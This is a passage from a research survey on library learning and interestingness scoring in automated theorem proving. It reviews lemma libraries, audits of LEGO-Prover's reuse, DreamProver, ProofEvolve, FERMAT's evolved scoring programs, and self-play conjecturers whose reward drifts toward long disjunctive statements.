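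A skill's usefulness also depends on which model uses it. *OpenSkill* (2026) reports an experiment in which four weaker models used skills written by Claude Opus 4.6. Skills from two of the three methods transferred reasonably well, but the weaker models did worse with skills from the third, AutoSkill, than with no skills. *EvoSkill* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, though for only one skill and two fairly similar benchmarks. A skill for persistent searching, learned on one question-answering benchmark, improved results on another by 5.3 percentage points without any changes.

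An agent may also need training to use a library well. In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025), an agent that was only prompted to write and use skills did worse than an ordinary agent. After reinforcement learning, it reused skills across related tasks and generated 59% fewer tokens than an agent trained without a library.

These results make it hard to assign a value to a single function. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) points out that the effects of individual skills do not add up to the effect of a library. For example, two skills that do the same job might each look valuable alone, but the second adds nothing once the library has the first. The number of skills in a library is also a poor measure of its value. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), which tests web agents on sites that have changed since they learned their skills, found that library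 size mostly reflects how a method collects skills. One method kept only 3 to 8 tools because it tested them before storing them.

*Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) comes closest to scoring abstractions before use. Its score is computed from only the skill descriptions and the task instructions. In the experiment, each library was split at the median score, and an agent received skills from one half at a time, with the same number of skills per task. Across three benchmarks totaling 809 tasks, the agent solved more with the high-scoring half. The score can therefore pick out useful skills in advance when the tasks are already written, but mathematicians often have to choose a definition before anyone has posed the questions it will help answer.

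## Lemma libraries for theorem proving and whether they are reused

Reuse is easier to study in proof assistants than in ordinary programming, because proof assistants check every step and can record which earlier results each proof relies on. Researchers can then look up whether later proofs used a stored lemma.

### Scoring unnamed lemmas

The proof assistant HOL Light breaks proofs into tiny logical steps, each of which proves a statement. People name very few of these statements. Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, has 23,323 named theorems and about 1.7 billion steps. In *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas*, Kaliszyk and Urban (2014) searched the unnamed statements for ones worth adding to the library. They had reason to think people's choices could be improved, because contributors had named duplicates and weak versions of some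 theorems and had repeatedly proved some strong lemmas without naming them.

Their most successful formula on HOL Light's core library was:

quality = U × D / S

- S is the number of symbols in the lemma.
- D counts the routes from the lemma down through its proof to axioms or named theorems, as an estimate of how hard it would be to prove again.
- U counts the routes from the lemma up to the named theorems that depend on it.

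Suppose lemma A follows from three named theorems and is used only to prove lemma B, which four named theorems use. If both lemmas have 6 symbols, both score 4 × 3 / 6 = 2. Once the program selects A, it treats A as named. B then follows from one named result, A, so its D falls from 3 to 1 and its score from 2 to 0.67. This makes the program less likely to fill the library with near copies.

D divided by S is a kind of compression ratio, and a long chain of useless definitions could make it very large. But U would be zero for the whole chain unless it led to a theorem someone had named. The formula therefore relies on human choices to tell useful lemmas from useless ones. On the core library, lemmas chosen with both U and D helped prove 58.8% of theorems, compared with at most 52.5% without D and 46.5% without U.

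Kaliszyk and Urban tested the lemmas with a system that selects relevant facts for each theorem and passes them to automatic provers for 30 seconds. The 14 best older methods together proved 63.1% of the core theorems. With the new lemmas, this rose to 76.5%, but some of those lemmas came from the human proof of the theorem being proved. When they excluded such lemmas, the best 14 methods, old and new, proved 66.2%. In the strictest test, they scored lemmas using only proofs that came before each theorem. On a tenth of the library, the success rate rose from 61.7% to 64.8%, a relative gain of about 5%.

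The system proved 21.4% more Flyspeck theorems than before, but its learning methods had also improved. Kaliszyk and Urban thought the lemmas alone probably accounted for a gain of 5% to 10%.

Adding lemmas helped only when they were selected. The new methods proved 28.8% of a sample from Flyspeck using only the named theorems, and 36.8% when 60,000 selected lemmas were added. Adding all of the roughly one million candidates lowered the rate to 21.0%.

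Some of the helpful lemmas were trivial, such as 1 − a + a = 1 and (−1) × (−1) = 1. No mathematician would name them, but an automatic prover with a 30-second limit can benefit from having them already proved. A score based on what helps a prover can therefore differ from mathematicians' taste and still measure usefulness correctly.

### LEGO-Prover's growing library

Kaliszyk and Urban mined proofs that people had already written. LEGO-Prover, which dates from 2023, instead uses a language model to write both the lemmas and the proofs, in the proof assistant Isabelle. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, describe two kinds of process that run at the same time and share a store of lemmas:

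1. A "prover" takes a problem with a proof in English, lists lemmas that might help, and rewrites the proof in small steps.
2. The prover retrieves stored lemmas that look relevant, adds them to its prompt and writes a formal proof, which Isabelle accepts or rejects.
3. An "evolver" tries to prove the lemmas on the list and stores those that Isabelle accepts.
4. The evolver also rewrites stored lemmas into versions that might help with unsolved problems.

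The prover retries unsolved problems up to 100 times. On miniF2F, a set of formalised competition problems, the LEGO-Prover paper reports that the system solved 45.5% of the test problems, or 50% when people wrote the English proofs. It reports 38.5% for Draft-Sketch-Prove, which turns an English proof directly into a formal one and stores nothing. The library was a natural explanation for the improvement, since LEGO-Prover had also collected more than 20,000 lemmas.

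### Two audits of reuse

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, searched LEGO-Prover's published logs for uses of its lemmas. They counted a retrieved lemma as used verbatim if a solution contained its full text, and as used by name if a solution contained its name. Use by name is the more generous measure because it still counts a lemma if the model changed the spacing or comments. Under either measure, a lemma counted as reused only if it appeared in at least two solutions.

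Only 1,233 of the roughly 20,000 lemmas were in the prompts that led to a solution. One of these lemmas appeared verbatim in two solutions. Six lemma names appeared in two solutions, and none appeared in three.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then gave each problem its own lemma store, so that lemmas could not be shared between problems. On 12 problems with 50 attempts each, this version solved one fewer problem than the normal version. The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit from sharing.

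They also examined TroVE, a similar system that stores Python functions. Across 3,201 test questions, only three correct solutions reused a stored function. When they stopped TroVE from using its library but still allowed 15 attempts per question, its accuracy on number theory rose from 25.8% to 29.0%.

In the 2025 audit, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran LEGO-Prover with newer models. Over three runs on the full miniF2F test set, GPT-4o-mini produced 189 successful proofs. A retrieved lemma appeared verbatim in 13 of them, and a lemma's name in 47, so the model could use what it was shown. But no lemma appeared verbatim in two solutions, and only one lemma's name appeared in two. That lemma was missing from the final proof because LEGO-Prover's repair rules replaced the faulty step that contained it. Smaller tests with GPT-4o and o3-mini found no reuse.

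The LEGO-Prover paper had said that many lemmas were useful as examples to adapt, even if the model couldn't use them directly. To test this, the 2025 audit measured "soft use". This is the smallest share of a lemma's words and symbols that one must delete or replace to find the lemma in the solution. Extra material in the solution between the matching parts doesn't count. An exact copy scores 0, and a lemma with 20 words and symbols, 3 of which need changing, scores 0.15.

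The researchers compared the lemmas that the prover retrieved with lemmas that the same model had written but the prover had not seen. The retrieved lemmas resembled at least one solution more closely, which suggests that the prover adapted them. But they were no more likely than the unseen lemmas to resemble two solutions. Most lemmas seem to have been too specific to help with a second problem.

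### The comparison at equal cost

LEGO-Prover's developers had given both systems the same number of attempts, but a LEGO-Prover attempt involves much more computation because it has an extra planning stage and the evolvers run throughout. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues estimated the difference from the price of the model calls. A LEGO-Prover attempt cost about 6 times as much as a Draft-Sketch-Prove attempt with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o, and 14 times as much with o3-mini. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved over three runs.

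| Model and share of the test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 25.0 | 29.2 | 22.2 |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

With GPT-4o and o3-mini, LEGO-Prover was ahead at an equal number of attempts, but its advantage disappeared or became negligible at equal cost. With GPT-4o-mini, it was behind even at an equal number of attempts.

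Cutting LEGO-Prover from 100 attempts to 17 could be unfair, because a library needs time to grow. The researchers therefore also gave Draft-Sketch-Prove more attempts, until it cost about as much as a full LEGO-Prover run. Draft-Sketch-Prove still did as well as LEGO-Prover or better with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The researchers could not afford to finish this comparison with o3-mini.

Extra computation is the simplest explanation for the gain first reported. Some of the gain may also have come from breaking problems into smaller steps and from the evolver retrying lemmas that had failed. A lemma may help only with the problem that prompted it, and then storing it achieves nothing.

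The audits do not show that lemma libraries can't work. MiniF2F's problems are varied and may have few lemmas in common, and some problems shared no retrieved lemmas with any other problem. The models were also much weaker than current ones.

### DreamProver's smaller library

Xujie Si, who worked on both audits, later co-supervised *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which reports frequent reuse. It adapts DreamCoder's cycle, which alternates between solving problems and looking for abstractions, to proofs in Lean. DreamProver starts with an empty library and about 100 training problems in a subject such as inequalities. In the wake stage, it tries to prove each problem and splits those it can't prove into smaller theorems.

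In the sleep stage, a language model describes each of these theorems in English, and DreamProver groups theorems with similar descriptions. The language model then proposes general lemmas for each group. DreamProver keeps a lemma only if it can prove the lemma in Lean, the lemma isn't nearly identical to a stored one, and the lemma's logical structure is close enough to that of at least one theorem in the group. When the library is full, DreamProver deletes the lemmas it has used least. The library stays below 100 lemmas, so all of them fit in the prompt and DreamProver doesn't need to select which ones to retrieve.

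The next table compares DreamProver with Hilbert, which also splits up problems but has no growing library. Both used GPT-5.3-Codex, and the test problems were separate from the training problems.

| | Inequalities | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems proved by Hilbert | 89 | 16 | 17 |
| Theorems proved by DreamProver | 104 | 37 | 26 |
| DreamProver proofs with a library lemma | 71 | 29 | 18 |
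| Library lemmas used | 35 of 41 | 29 of 75 | 19 of 39 |
| Total uses | 93 | 37 | 23 |

These lemmas came from training problems, so even one use on a test problem is reuse. But the totals imply that at least 21 of the 29 number theory lemmas, and at least 15 of the 19 in combinatorics, were used only once. In inequalities, the lemmas that DreamProver used at all averaged 2.7 uses each, perhaps because proofs of inequalities rely on a few standard tricks.

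Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system and retested it on the inequalities. The full system proved 104 theorems, but only 55 without a library. A version that made one pass through the training problems and retrieved lemmas in the style of LEGO-Prover proved 61. Removing only the repeated cycles reduced the total to 76. Removing grouping as well reduced it to 53, slightly fewer than with no library, so a large and poorly chosen library did more harm than good, as in Flyspeck.

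This is much better evidence of reuse than a higher success rate alone. DreamProver also generated about half as many tokens per test problem as Hilbert, though this count appears to leave out the tokens used to build the library. It is less clear how much taste the program showed, because Zhang and colleagues note that the proposed lemmas are typically well-known theorems in a clean form. The language model may have recalled lemmas that mathematicians had already found useful, and the training problems may have helped it choose among them.

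### ProofEvolve with and without its library

*ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan et al., 2026) also saves lemmas from failed attempts. It records a proof as a network of goals, and when Lean accepts the proof of any goal, it stores a general version. For example, while working on a problem about a whole number n greater than 100, it might prove that n² + n is even. The proof never uses the condition that n is greater than 100, so the stored lemma would cover every whole number. If a later goal has the same form, ProofEvolve can apply the lemma, and any conditions it can't immediately verify become new goals.

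Ye and colleagues found that ProofEvolve solved 19.8% of the targets when its library could grow from one target to the next, and 7.3% when they reset the library before each target and kept everything else the same. But they had built each later target out of lemmas that earlier targets establish. The result shows that ProofEvolve can find and apply a stored lemma when one would help, which LEGO-Prover hardly ever did across problems. The test didn't measure how often a stored lemma would help with ordinary problems.

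A separate test used competition-style theorems from the Lean Workbook collection. The language model Qwen3.5 attempted 9,584 of these once each, and its 5,546 correct proofs became the library. After removing duplicates, Ye and colleagues used five other language models to look for test theorems that were nearly the same as something in the library, and excluded 256 of 1,000. Qwen3.5 then attempted each of the remaining 744 once, with different material in its prompt.

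| Material in the prompt | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| No library proofs | 49.5% |
| 8 random library proofs | 49.6% |
| 8 relevant library proofs | 53.4% |
| 64 relevant library proofs | 54.8% |

The random proofs made almost no difference, so the gain came from relevant material and not just from a longer prompt with more Lean examples. But the new proofs could not cite the library's theorems as lemmas. The library served as worked examples, which is closer to soft use than to the mechanism in the controlled test.

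Ye and colleagues also report that over three runs, the model succeeded 351 times with relevant proofs where it had failed without them, and that 322 of these successes did not copy a proof from the prompt. However, a net gain of 3.9 percentage points over 3 × 744 attempts is only about 87 more successes, so the model must also have failed about 264 times with the relevant proofs where it had succeeded without them. Much of the 351 is therefore variation between attempts, and the figure for copying is little evidence of what caused the gain.

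On three competition benchmarks, ProofEvolve solved an average of 57.8% of problems with Claude Opus 4.8, while the next-best system, LEAP, solved 50.5% with the same model and a matched budget. LEAP shares lemmas only within a problem, but the systems also differ in other ways, so lemma sharing may not explain the whole gap. On one benchmark of 60 problems, ProofEvolve solved 32 on average, but only 14 without the operation that applies stored results. That operation also reuses results within a problem, so the drop does not isolate the benefit of keeping a library across problems.

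### What a fair test requires

Both systems must use the same amount of compute, including what it takes to build the library. In the Lean Workbook test, building the library took 9,584 attempts, or about 13 per test theorem. Thirteen extra attempts at each theorem might well have raised the success rate by more than 3.9 points. If the library later helped with a million theorems, building it would have taken only about a hundredth of an attempt per theorem, and even a small gain could be worthwhile. A fair evaluation would therefore include how many problems a library must serve before its benefit justifies the compute used to build it.

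A program that builds a lemma library should be compared with the same program when its library is emptied before each problem. Comparing two different systems also measures differences in how they search, split up problems and correct mistakes.

A third version of the program should get random lemmas from the same library. If it does as well as the version with relevant lemmas, the benefit came from having examples in the prompt, not from choosing relevant ones.

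The tasks used to test a lemma library must not have been designed to need its lemmas. They also need screening for near copies of those lemmas, because otherwise the library can succeed by containing the answers.

| Test | Equal compute | Reset or absent library | Random library | Tasks not built for reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma mining, HOL Light | Proof search only | Yes | No | Yes |
| LEGO-Prover audits | Yes | Yes, on 12 problems | No | Yes |
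| DreamProver, inequalities | Test problems only | Yes | No | Yes |
| ProofEvolve, controlled test | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ProofEvolve, Lean Workbook | Test problems only | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers should also count how often library lemmas appear in the final proofs. DreamProver provides the best evidence on this point, but the Lean Workbook test had better controls and showed a much smaller gain. Repeating the DreamProver experiment with random lemmas and a full account of the resources used would be more informative than another benchmark record.

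### From one-off proofs to library mathematics

Many of the largest AI-written proofs are not organised as libraries. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines. Earlier in 2026, Math Inc used AI to formalise Maryna Viazovska's sphere-packing results in about 200,000 lines. Bessis objects that this formalisation has no intelligible interface, meaning definitions and lemmas that other people could build on, and thinks nobody should merge it into a shared library. He contrasts it with Mathlib, whose carefully chosen definitions made such AI formalisations possible.

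The blog post *Canonization and the Overhang* quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich's term "canonization" for the missing work of turning a one-off formalisation into library mathematics that is "general, reusable, coherent, efficient, and compatible with the rest". Kontorovich calls this work extremely difficult and time-consuming because it often changes the definitions and sometimes the statement of the theorem.

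A proof about spheres in eight dimensions might include a lemma about functions on eight-dimensional space. Library maintainers would want the lemma for any number of dimensions, stated with the library's existing definitions of functions and distance. Someone has to find out whether the general version is true, whether the library already has something similar, and which other proofs would break if a definition changed. Lean can check each new version, but it can't determine which version is worth having.

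Mathlib relies on people for most of these decisions. Reviewers must approve every contribution, and programs called linters check for common mistakes. AI can now produce formal proofs much faster than reviewers can read them. In *agri math*, Jiang, who develops open AI models for mathematics, notes that AI has led people to dispute whether Mathlib is still maintainable. Jiang wants the community to enforce standards and reward useful contributions.

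It may be possible to automate part of this work. *VeriBase* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns verified programs into a shared Lean library. For example, the system took a program that sorts numbers by their last digit, extracted the step that inserts a number in the right place, and generalised that step to insert any item under any ordering rule. It generalised the theorems about the step in the same way and checked them again in Lean. Finally, the system compares new functions and theorems with those already in the library, skips what the library covers, and merges what overlaps.

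VeriBase produced a library of 1,609 code definitions and 3,239 theorems from 4,191 programs. The library raised the average success rate from 63.0% to 73.0% on three benchmarks that had not contributed to it. A fourth benchmark came with supporting theorems written by people. AI models completed an average of 56.3% of its tasks when these theorems were removed, and 77.0% when a VeriBase library replaced them. One of the models, GLM 5.2, completed 81.0% with the VeriBase library and 84.0% with the human theorems.

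This is the closest comparison so far between a machine-made library and a human one, though software is a favourable case because so many programs sort, search and merge lists. VeriBase also keeps each program's original specification fixed while it generalises the code, whereas mathematicians who canonize a proof may have to reconsider what the theorem should say.

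## Searching for an interestingness score by trial and reward

Researchers can judge a scoring rule, like a lemma library, by its results. They can let a program explore mathematics guided by the rule and count what it finds. They can also use this test to search for good rules automatically, whereas Lenat had to write his by hand. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, had a language model write small scoring programs and kept those that led the exploring program to the most textbook mathematics.

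### FERMAT's graph, actions and reward

The explorer works in FERMAT, an environment modelled on HR. FERMAT stores a theory as a graph that grows during exploration. Each node is a definition, a conjecture or a theorem, and the edges record which earlier nodes it came from and by which rule. A definition's node holds its formula, lists of known examples and non-examples, and a Python function that evaluates the formula where possible.

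Nine rules make new definitions from old ones. Four others make conjectures, for example that one concept implies another or that a concept has no examples. The last kind of action gives a number theory conjecture to Z3, an automatic prover, which has two seconds to prove it or find a counterexample.

If the explorer starts with only zero, equality and the operation "add 1", it can reach the primes like this:

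1. Repeating "add 1" gives addition.
2. Repeating addition gives multiplication.
3. Asking whether some multiple of a equals b gives "a divides b".
4. Counting the numbers that divide n gives the number of divisors.
5. Requiring that number to be 2 gives the primes.

Requiring it to be 6 in the last step gives Gowers's hexal numbers.

The explorer earns a reward of 1 for each new node that appears on a hidden list, and nothing for any other node. The number theory list has 180 entries, mostly from an introductory book of olympiad problems, plus a few famous conjectures. The entries range from basic facts, such as every number dividing itself, to Goldbach's conjecture. A second list has 67 entries about the field with 27 elements, a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

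Tsoukalas and colleagues deliberately included duplicates in the lists. An even number can be defined as a number that 2 divides or as twice some number, and they wanted to reward the explorer for either definition. A total of 24 rewards may therefore represent fewer than 24 ideas.

The explorer uses the interestingness score twice in each step. It first samples a few definitions to build on, favouring those with high scores. It then tries a random selection of the possible actions on them, scores the results, and picks one action, again favouring high scores. Each episode lasts 60 seconds.

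### EvoAbstract's scoring programs

EvoAbstract searches for scores by evolving a population of scoring programs. It gives a language model, GPT-4o-mini, some of the best programs so far, and the model writes a new one. EvoAbstract runs the new program in 16 episodes and uses the average reward as the program's fitness. It keeps four separate populations, called islands, so that one early success does not take over the search. A run has 64 rounds and takes about 18 hours on 64 processors.

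Every eight rounds, the language model also picks out useful pieces of code from high-scoring programs and turns them into general functions. Each island can add up to two of these to its library, and later programs on that island can call them. This step applies library learning to the scoring programs themselves. Without it, EvoAbstract is essentially FunSearch, an earlier method for evolving programs with a language model, so FunSearch serves as a baseline for evolution without library learning.

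The table shows the average number of listed items found per episode, with standard deviations in brackets. The standard deviations cover the best program's score across four runs for the two evolved methods, and 64 evaluations for the other rows.

| Score | Number theory from zero and "add 1" | Number theory from basic arithmetic | Field with 27 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 (2.25) | 4.44 (2.23) | 2.33 (1.20) |
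| HR's comprehensibility | 8.23 (2.84) | 8.55 (3.22) | 5.38 (1.89) |
| HR's measures, equal weights | 6.57 (2.45) | 5.93 (2.82) | 3.93 (2.82) |
| GPT-4o in one attempt, average | 5.26 (1.11) | 6.46 (1.98) | 2.36 (0.40) |
| GPT-4o in one attempt, best of 64 | 8.21 (4.09) | 9.45 (3.44) | 3.50 (1.87) |
| Evolution without abstraction (FunSearch) | 10.23 (1.70) | 22.41 (2.68) | 11.34 (4.09) |
| Evolution with abstraction (EvoAbstract) | 9.62 (2.97) | 23.98 (10.50) | 9.82 (4.83) |

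Evolution helped. When the explorer started from basic arithmetic, both evolved methods found more than twice as many items as the best of 64 programs written by GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o is a larger model than the one that wrote the evolved programs. The best hand-written measure was comprehensibility, which favours concepts that took few steps to build. Combining it with HR's other measures gave worse results.

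GPT-4o's programs show how a plausible score can go wrong. One of them gives 40% of its weight to a term that grows with the number of steps behind a concept. For a concept with one input, this term contributes 0.14 after one step and 0.48 after ten. Building on the latest concept therefore nearly always scores higher than going back to an early one, and the explorer produced increasingly convoluted objects that were not on the list. HR's comprehensibility measure has the opposite bias, which suits a list made up largely of basic facts.

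### Early gains and lock-in

Adding abstraction raised the average in one of the three settings, number theory from basic arithmetic, and lowered it in the other two. The gain was 1.57 items, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 10.50 across EvoAbstract's four runs. The losses were also small compared with the spread, so the experiment doesn't show whether abstraction helps or hurts.

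In the two settings where EvoAbstract ended behind FunSearch, it improved faster at first but then levelled off while FunSearch kept improving. Tsoukalas and colleagues call this "lock-in". Once the library holds functions that have worked well, the language model tends to assemble new programs from them, and the programs become too similar for evolution to find anything better.

The schedule may have made this worse. EvoAbstract works on one randomly chosen island per round, so each island gets only about two turns between abstraction phases. EvoAbstract can therefore store functions after very little testing, and its published algorithm, unlike DreamProver's, has no step that removes them. Some of the stored functions are hardly abstractions. One for "comprehensive connectivity" just passes its inputs to an older connectivity function and returns the result.

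### What the evolved scores reward

The evolved programs are short enough to read. They cannot see a definition's formula, but they can look up facts about its node, such as how many steps it took to build, which rules made it, how many nodes depend on it, and which examples it has. The best program from the first setting is a weighted sum of ten such quantities, several of which resemble HR's measures. The largest weight, 0.2, goes to "influence":

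influence = (ancestors + descendants) / (1 + concepts + conjectures)

The ancestors of a node are the nodes used to build it, and its descendants are the nodes built from it.

A readable score is easier to check than a neural network, but people still need to check it, because the names of its quantities can be misleading. "Uniqueness" counts the examples of a concept that are not also non-examples, then divides by one more than the number of examples. Nothing can be both an example and a non-example of the same concept, so any concept with ten examples scores 10/11, even if many other concepts have exactly the same examples. In effect, the program gives a tenth of a point to any concept with plenty of examples.

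Prime and hexal numbers come from the same two rules applied to "divides", so this program would give a new node for either nearly the same score. The main difference at that stage is that more small numbers are prime than hexal. The primes could score higher later through their descendants, if the explorer happened to build on them.

Even the best scores overrated equality. The explorer needs equality early on, but kept returning to it and filled the theory with redundant or empty statements. The influence formula may be one reason. If 50 of a theory's 99 concepts and conjectures descend from equality, its influence is 50/100 = 0.5. Each empty conjecture about equality adds a descendant, making the explorer more likely to choose equality again. Aksenov and colleagues' random walk over Mathlib has a similar weakness.

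Primality caused a different problem. Much of the number theory list depends on it, including many theorems and famous conjectures, so the explorer has to find it first. When it started from basic arithmetic, it sometimes found primality, but by then the graph was so large that the useful next steps were lost among the other possible actions. The graph also fills up with equivalent definitions, which FERMAT cannot merge because checking for them with Z3 took too much computation as theories grew.

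The explorer also found few of the listed conjectures, perhaps because there are fewer correct ways to state a conjecture than to build a definition. In the finite field, for example, it defined the operation of adding an element to itself three times but never conjectured that the result is always zero.

### Taste or imitation

Rediscovery is a good test because people already agree that the primes are worth defining. It is also harder to pass from memory than it might seem, because GPT-4o-mini's training data certainly covered primes, but the model has to express that knowledge as a general formula over features of the graph. A scoring program has access to a concept's examples, so it could pass the test by checking whether they are 2, 3, 5 and 7, but the published programs only count the examples.

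Still, the reward measures agreement with a list. A definition that would open up a new field earns nothing if it is missing from the list, just like the hexal numbers. The numbers with unusually many divisors that Ramanujan studied would also earn nothing unless the compilers thought of them. Training on this reward does not encourage an explorer to look for mathematics that people have overlooked.

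FERMAT's reward also treats all entries alike. With 60 seconds per episode, a score can do well by leading the explorer to many shallow facts, and even the best average in number theory was 24 of 180 entries. A score that helps find listed items quickly is useful for guiding a search, but it doesn't necessarily measure how much each item matters, so it is closer to Eurisko's MyWorth than to its Worth.

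The comparison with HR is also somewhat unfair. Evolution selected programs by how many listed items they found, and the final results use the same lists, an advantage HR's measures never had. A stronger test would evolve a score on number theory and try it on finite fields, or evolve it on half of a textbook and test it on the other half. A score that still did well would capture something about mathematical concepts in general, although it would still reflect what people have chosen.

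### Rewarding barely provable conjectures

Self-play provers don't need a list of good concepts. In self-play, a model sets problems for itself or for another model, and both the setter and the solver learn from the results. The setter, usually called the conjecturer, earns a reward for statements the prover can prove only with difficulty, because easy statements teach the prover little and impossible ones give it no correct proofs to learn from. As the prover improves, the conjecturer has to find harder statements, much as Schmidhuber's curious programs had to find new patterns once they had learned the old ones.

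Minimo, a system from 2024, starts with an untrained model and the axioms of a small mathematical domain. It works within the initial definitions and adds none of its own. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, applied the same idea to language models that already knew some Lean or Isabelle. Their conjecturer reads a theorem, its proof and a lemma used in the proof, and writes a related statement. The prover makes 32 attempts at each new statement. A conjecture can become training material for the conjecturer if:

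- between 1 and 8 of the 32 proofs are correct, a pass rate above 0 and at most 1/4
- a correct proof uses the given lemma
- its shortest proof is not too short compared with its statement

The third test removes the 20% of remaining conjectures with the lowest ratio of proof length to statement length. This ratio, the familiar proxy for depth, lets STP reject statements that are long but shallow. STP then gives more weight to conjectures that resemble unproved statements in its training set, so that the conjecturer's output is not confined to a single topic.

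In Lean, STP generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs, and proved 28.5% of the statements in Lean Workbook. The previous best was 13.2%, from a system that trained only on its own successful proofs of existing statements. STP's result is better than it looks, because many of the statements are false or badly translated. Dong and Ma checked 20 of the unproved statements by hand, found only 7 provable, and estimated that a perfect prover could prove between 38.7% and 68.5% of all the statements.

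The conjectures helped by giving the prover more to learn from. At one point in an experiment with Isabelle, only 131 of the prover's 2.5 million attempts at unproved statements from the training set had been correct. It proved at least 47% of the conjectures. Including the conjectures in the final round of training also raised results on two other benchmarks by 2 to 3 percentage points.

### How the conjectures drift

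Whether a statement is barely provable depends on the prover as well as the statement, and has no necessary connection with the statement's mathematical value. Suppose a prover succeeds half the time on each of three unrelated, routine claims. If its successes are independent, it will prove all three together one time in eight. Joining the claims with "and" therefore turns three statements that are too easy for STP's reward into one that qualifies, without adding any mathematics. This works whether the claims are about primes or Gowers's hexal numbers.

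Dong and Ma print three hand-picked conjectures from the last round. The first is a reasonable generalisation of an inequality. The second weakens the theorem that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1 to the claim that xⁿ − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1 on division by x − 1, when the remainder is always 0. Dong and Ma call this conjecture "somewhat unusual". The third sensibly replaces a specific number in an infinite sum with a variable a, but adds the unnecessary condition that a lies between 0 and 1.

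STP's filters did not fully solve the variety problem either. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), STP's conjectures cluster on particular topics even when the starting theorems are diverse. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) report a related fault in Minimo, whose conjectures grew longer and more complicated instead of deeper.

Chen and Li suggest why more proofs need not mean better mathematics. They treat theorems as points in a graph and join two of them if every prover of a given kind has nearly the same chance of proving each. If the graph is well enough connected, the number of provable theorems grows exponentially with the number of training rounds, even if the conjecturer just moves at random from theorem to neighbouring theorem. But these theorems could all be arithmetic problems of increasing length.

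They therefore propose counting the theorems within a few steps of anything the prover can already prove. If two provers can each prove six theorems, and one prover's six are bunched together while the other's are spread over two distant clusters, the second prover has more within reach. To train for this, Chen and Li take the conjecturer's output, let it spread through the graph for τ random steps, and measure how evenly it ends up:

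diversity = 1 / (sum over theorems x of q(x)² / π(x))

Here q(x) is the probability of ending at theorem x, and π(x) is a weight that corrects for theorems with many neighbours. If all the weights are 1 and the output spreads evenly over 100 theorems, the diversity is 1/(100 × 0.01²) = 100. If the output is always the same theorem, the diversity is 1.

This would penalise a conjecturer that keeps writing variants of one problem, but not one that explores many kinds of worthless mathematics, because the graph records only which theorems are similarly hard to prove.

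### Adding a guide

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, measured the drift directly and tested a remedy. They began with 3,323 Lean problems, mostly competition and school mathematics, and a prover with 7 billion parameters. For each unsolved problem, the conjecturer writes an easier statement that might help with it. The prover makes eight attempts at the statement, and a third copy of the model, the Guide, rates it. The reward is:

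reward = (1 − solve rate) × Guide score

The first factor is 0 if the prover never succeeds or if the solve rate is in the top 30% of the batch. The Guide rates relevance to the unsolved problem from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 1 if there are unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. The score is relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy), with a minimum of 0, but it is set to 0 if complexity is 3 or 4. Three made-up conjectures show the effect.

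| Conjecture | Solve rate | Guide score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant lemma with a single clear conclusion | 2/8 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 0.75 × 7 = 5.25 |
| Equally relevant, with a three-part conclusion and an unneeded assumption | 2/8 | 4 + 1 + 0 = 5 | 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 |
| Long list of unrelated alternatives joined by "or" | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |

Without the Guide, the conjecturer came to produce mostly the third kind. After about 4 million generated outputs, it began to produce many more provable statements, but most had long conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or". The share of such conclusions rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% in the original problems, and the average conclusion became nearly ten times as long. With the Guide, the share and the average length both stayed close to those of the original problems.

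The effect on problem-solving was much smaller. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run to estimate the share of problems it would eventually solve, which was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The 1.6-percentage-point difference is only slightly larger than the fits' uncertainty of about 1.1 points. However, the version with the Guide was also ahead throughout the actual runs, so the benefit is probably real.

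Showing the conjecturer an unsolved problem seems to have mattered more. When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide and also stopped showing the conjecturer unsolved problems, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original problems. In this version they prompted the conjecturer for theorems that were "interesting and mathematically meaningful", which evidently did not help. It still produced many statements that were difficult for the prover, but they were useless for solving the original problems.

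Bailey and colleagues also tested a conjecturer that never trains, since it cannot learn to exploit its reward. It beat ordinary reinforcement learning but did worse than the conjecturer trained without a Guide, even though the trained one drifted. The frozen conjecturer did worse because the prover soon mastered everything it could write.

The reward also works only if the prover's attempts at a problem sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. With a different training method, the prover came to solve each problem either every time or never. Nearly all conjectures then earned zero reward, so the conjecturer had almost nothing to learn from, and self-play did no better than training without it.

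With the full method, the small prover eventually solved more of the 3,323 problems than a model almost a hundred times its size did in four attempts at each. It also overtook STP after about a million generated outputs. But people supplied much of the taste. They wrote the original problems, and Bailey and colleagues developed the Guide's instructions by identifying faults in the conjectures from a long trial run and adding directions to mark down conjectures with those faults. The complexity scale explicitly mentions statements joined by "or". The figures for length and alternatives therefore show that the Guide suppressed faults covered by its instructions, and a longer run might produce others.

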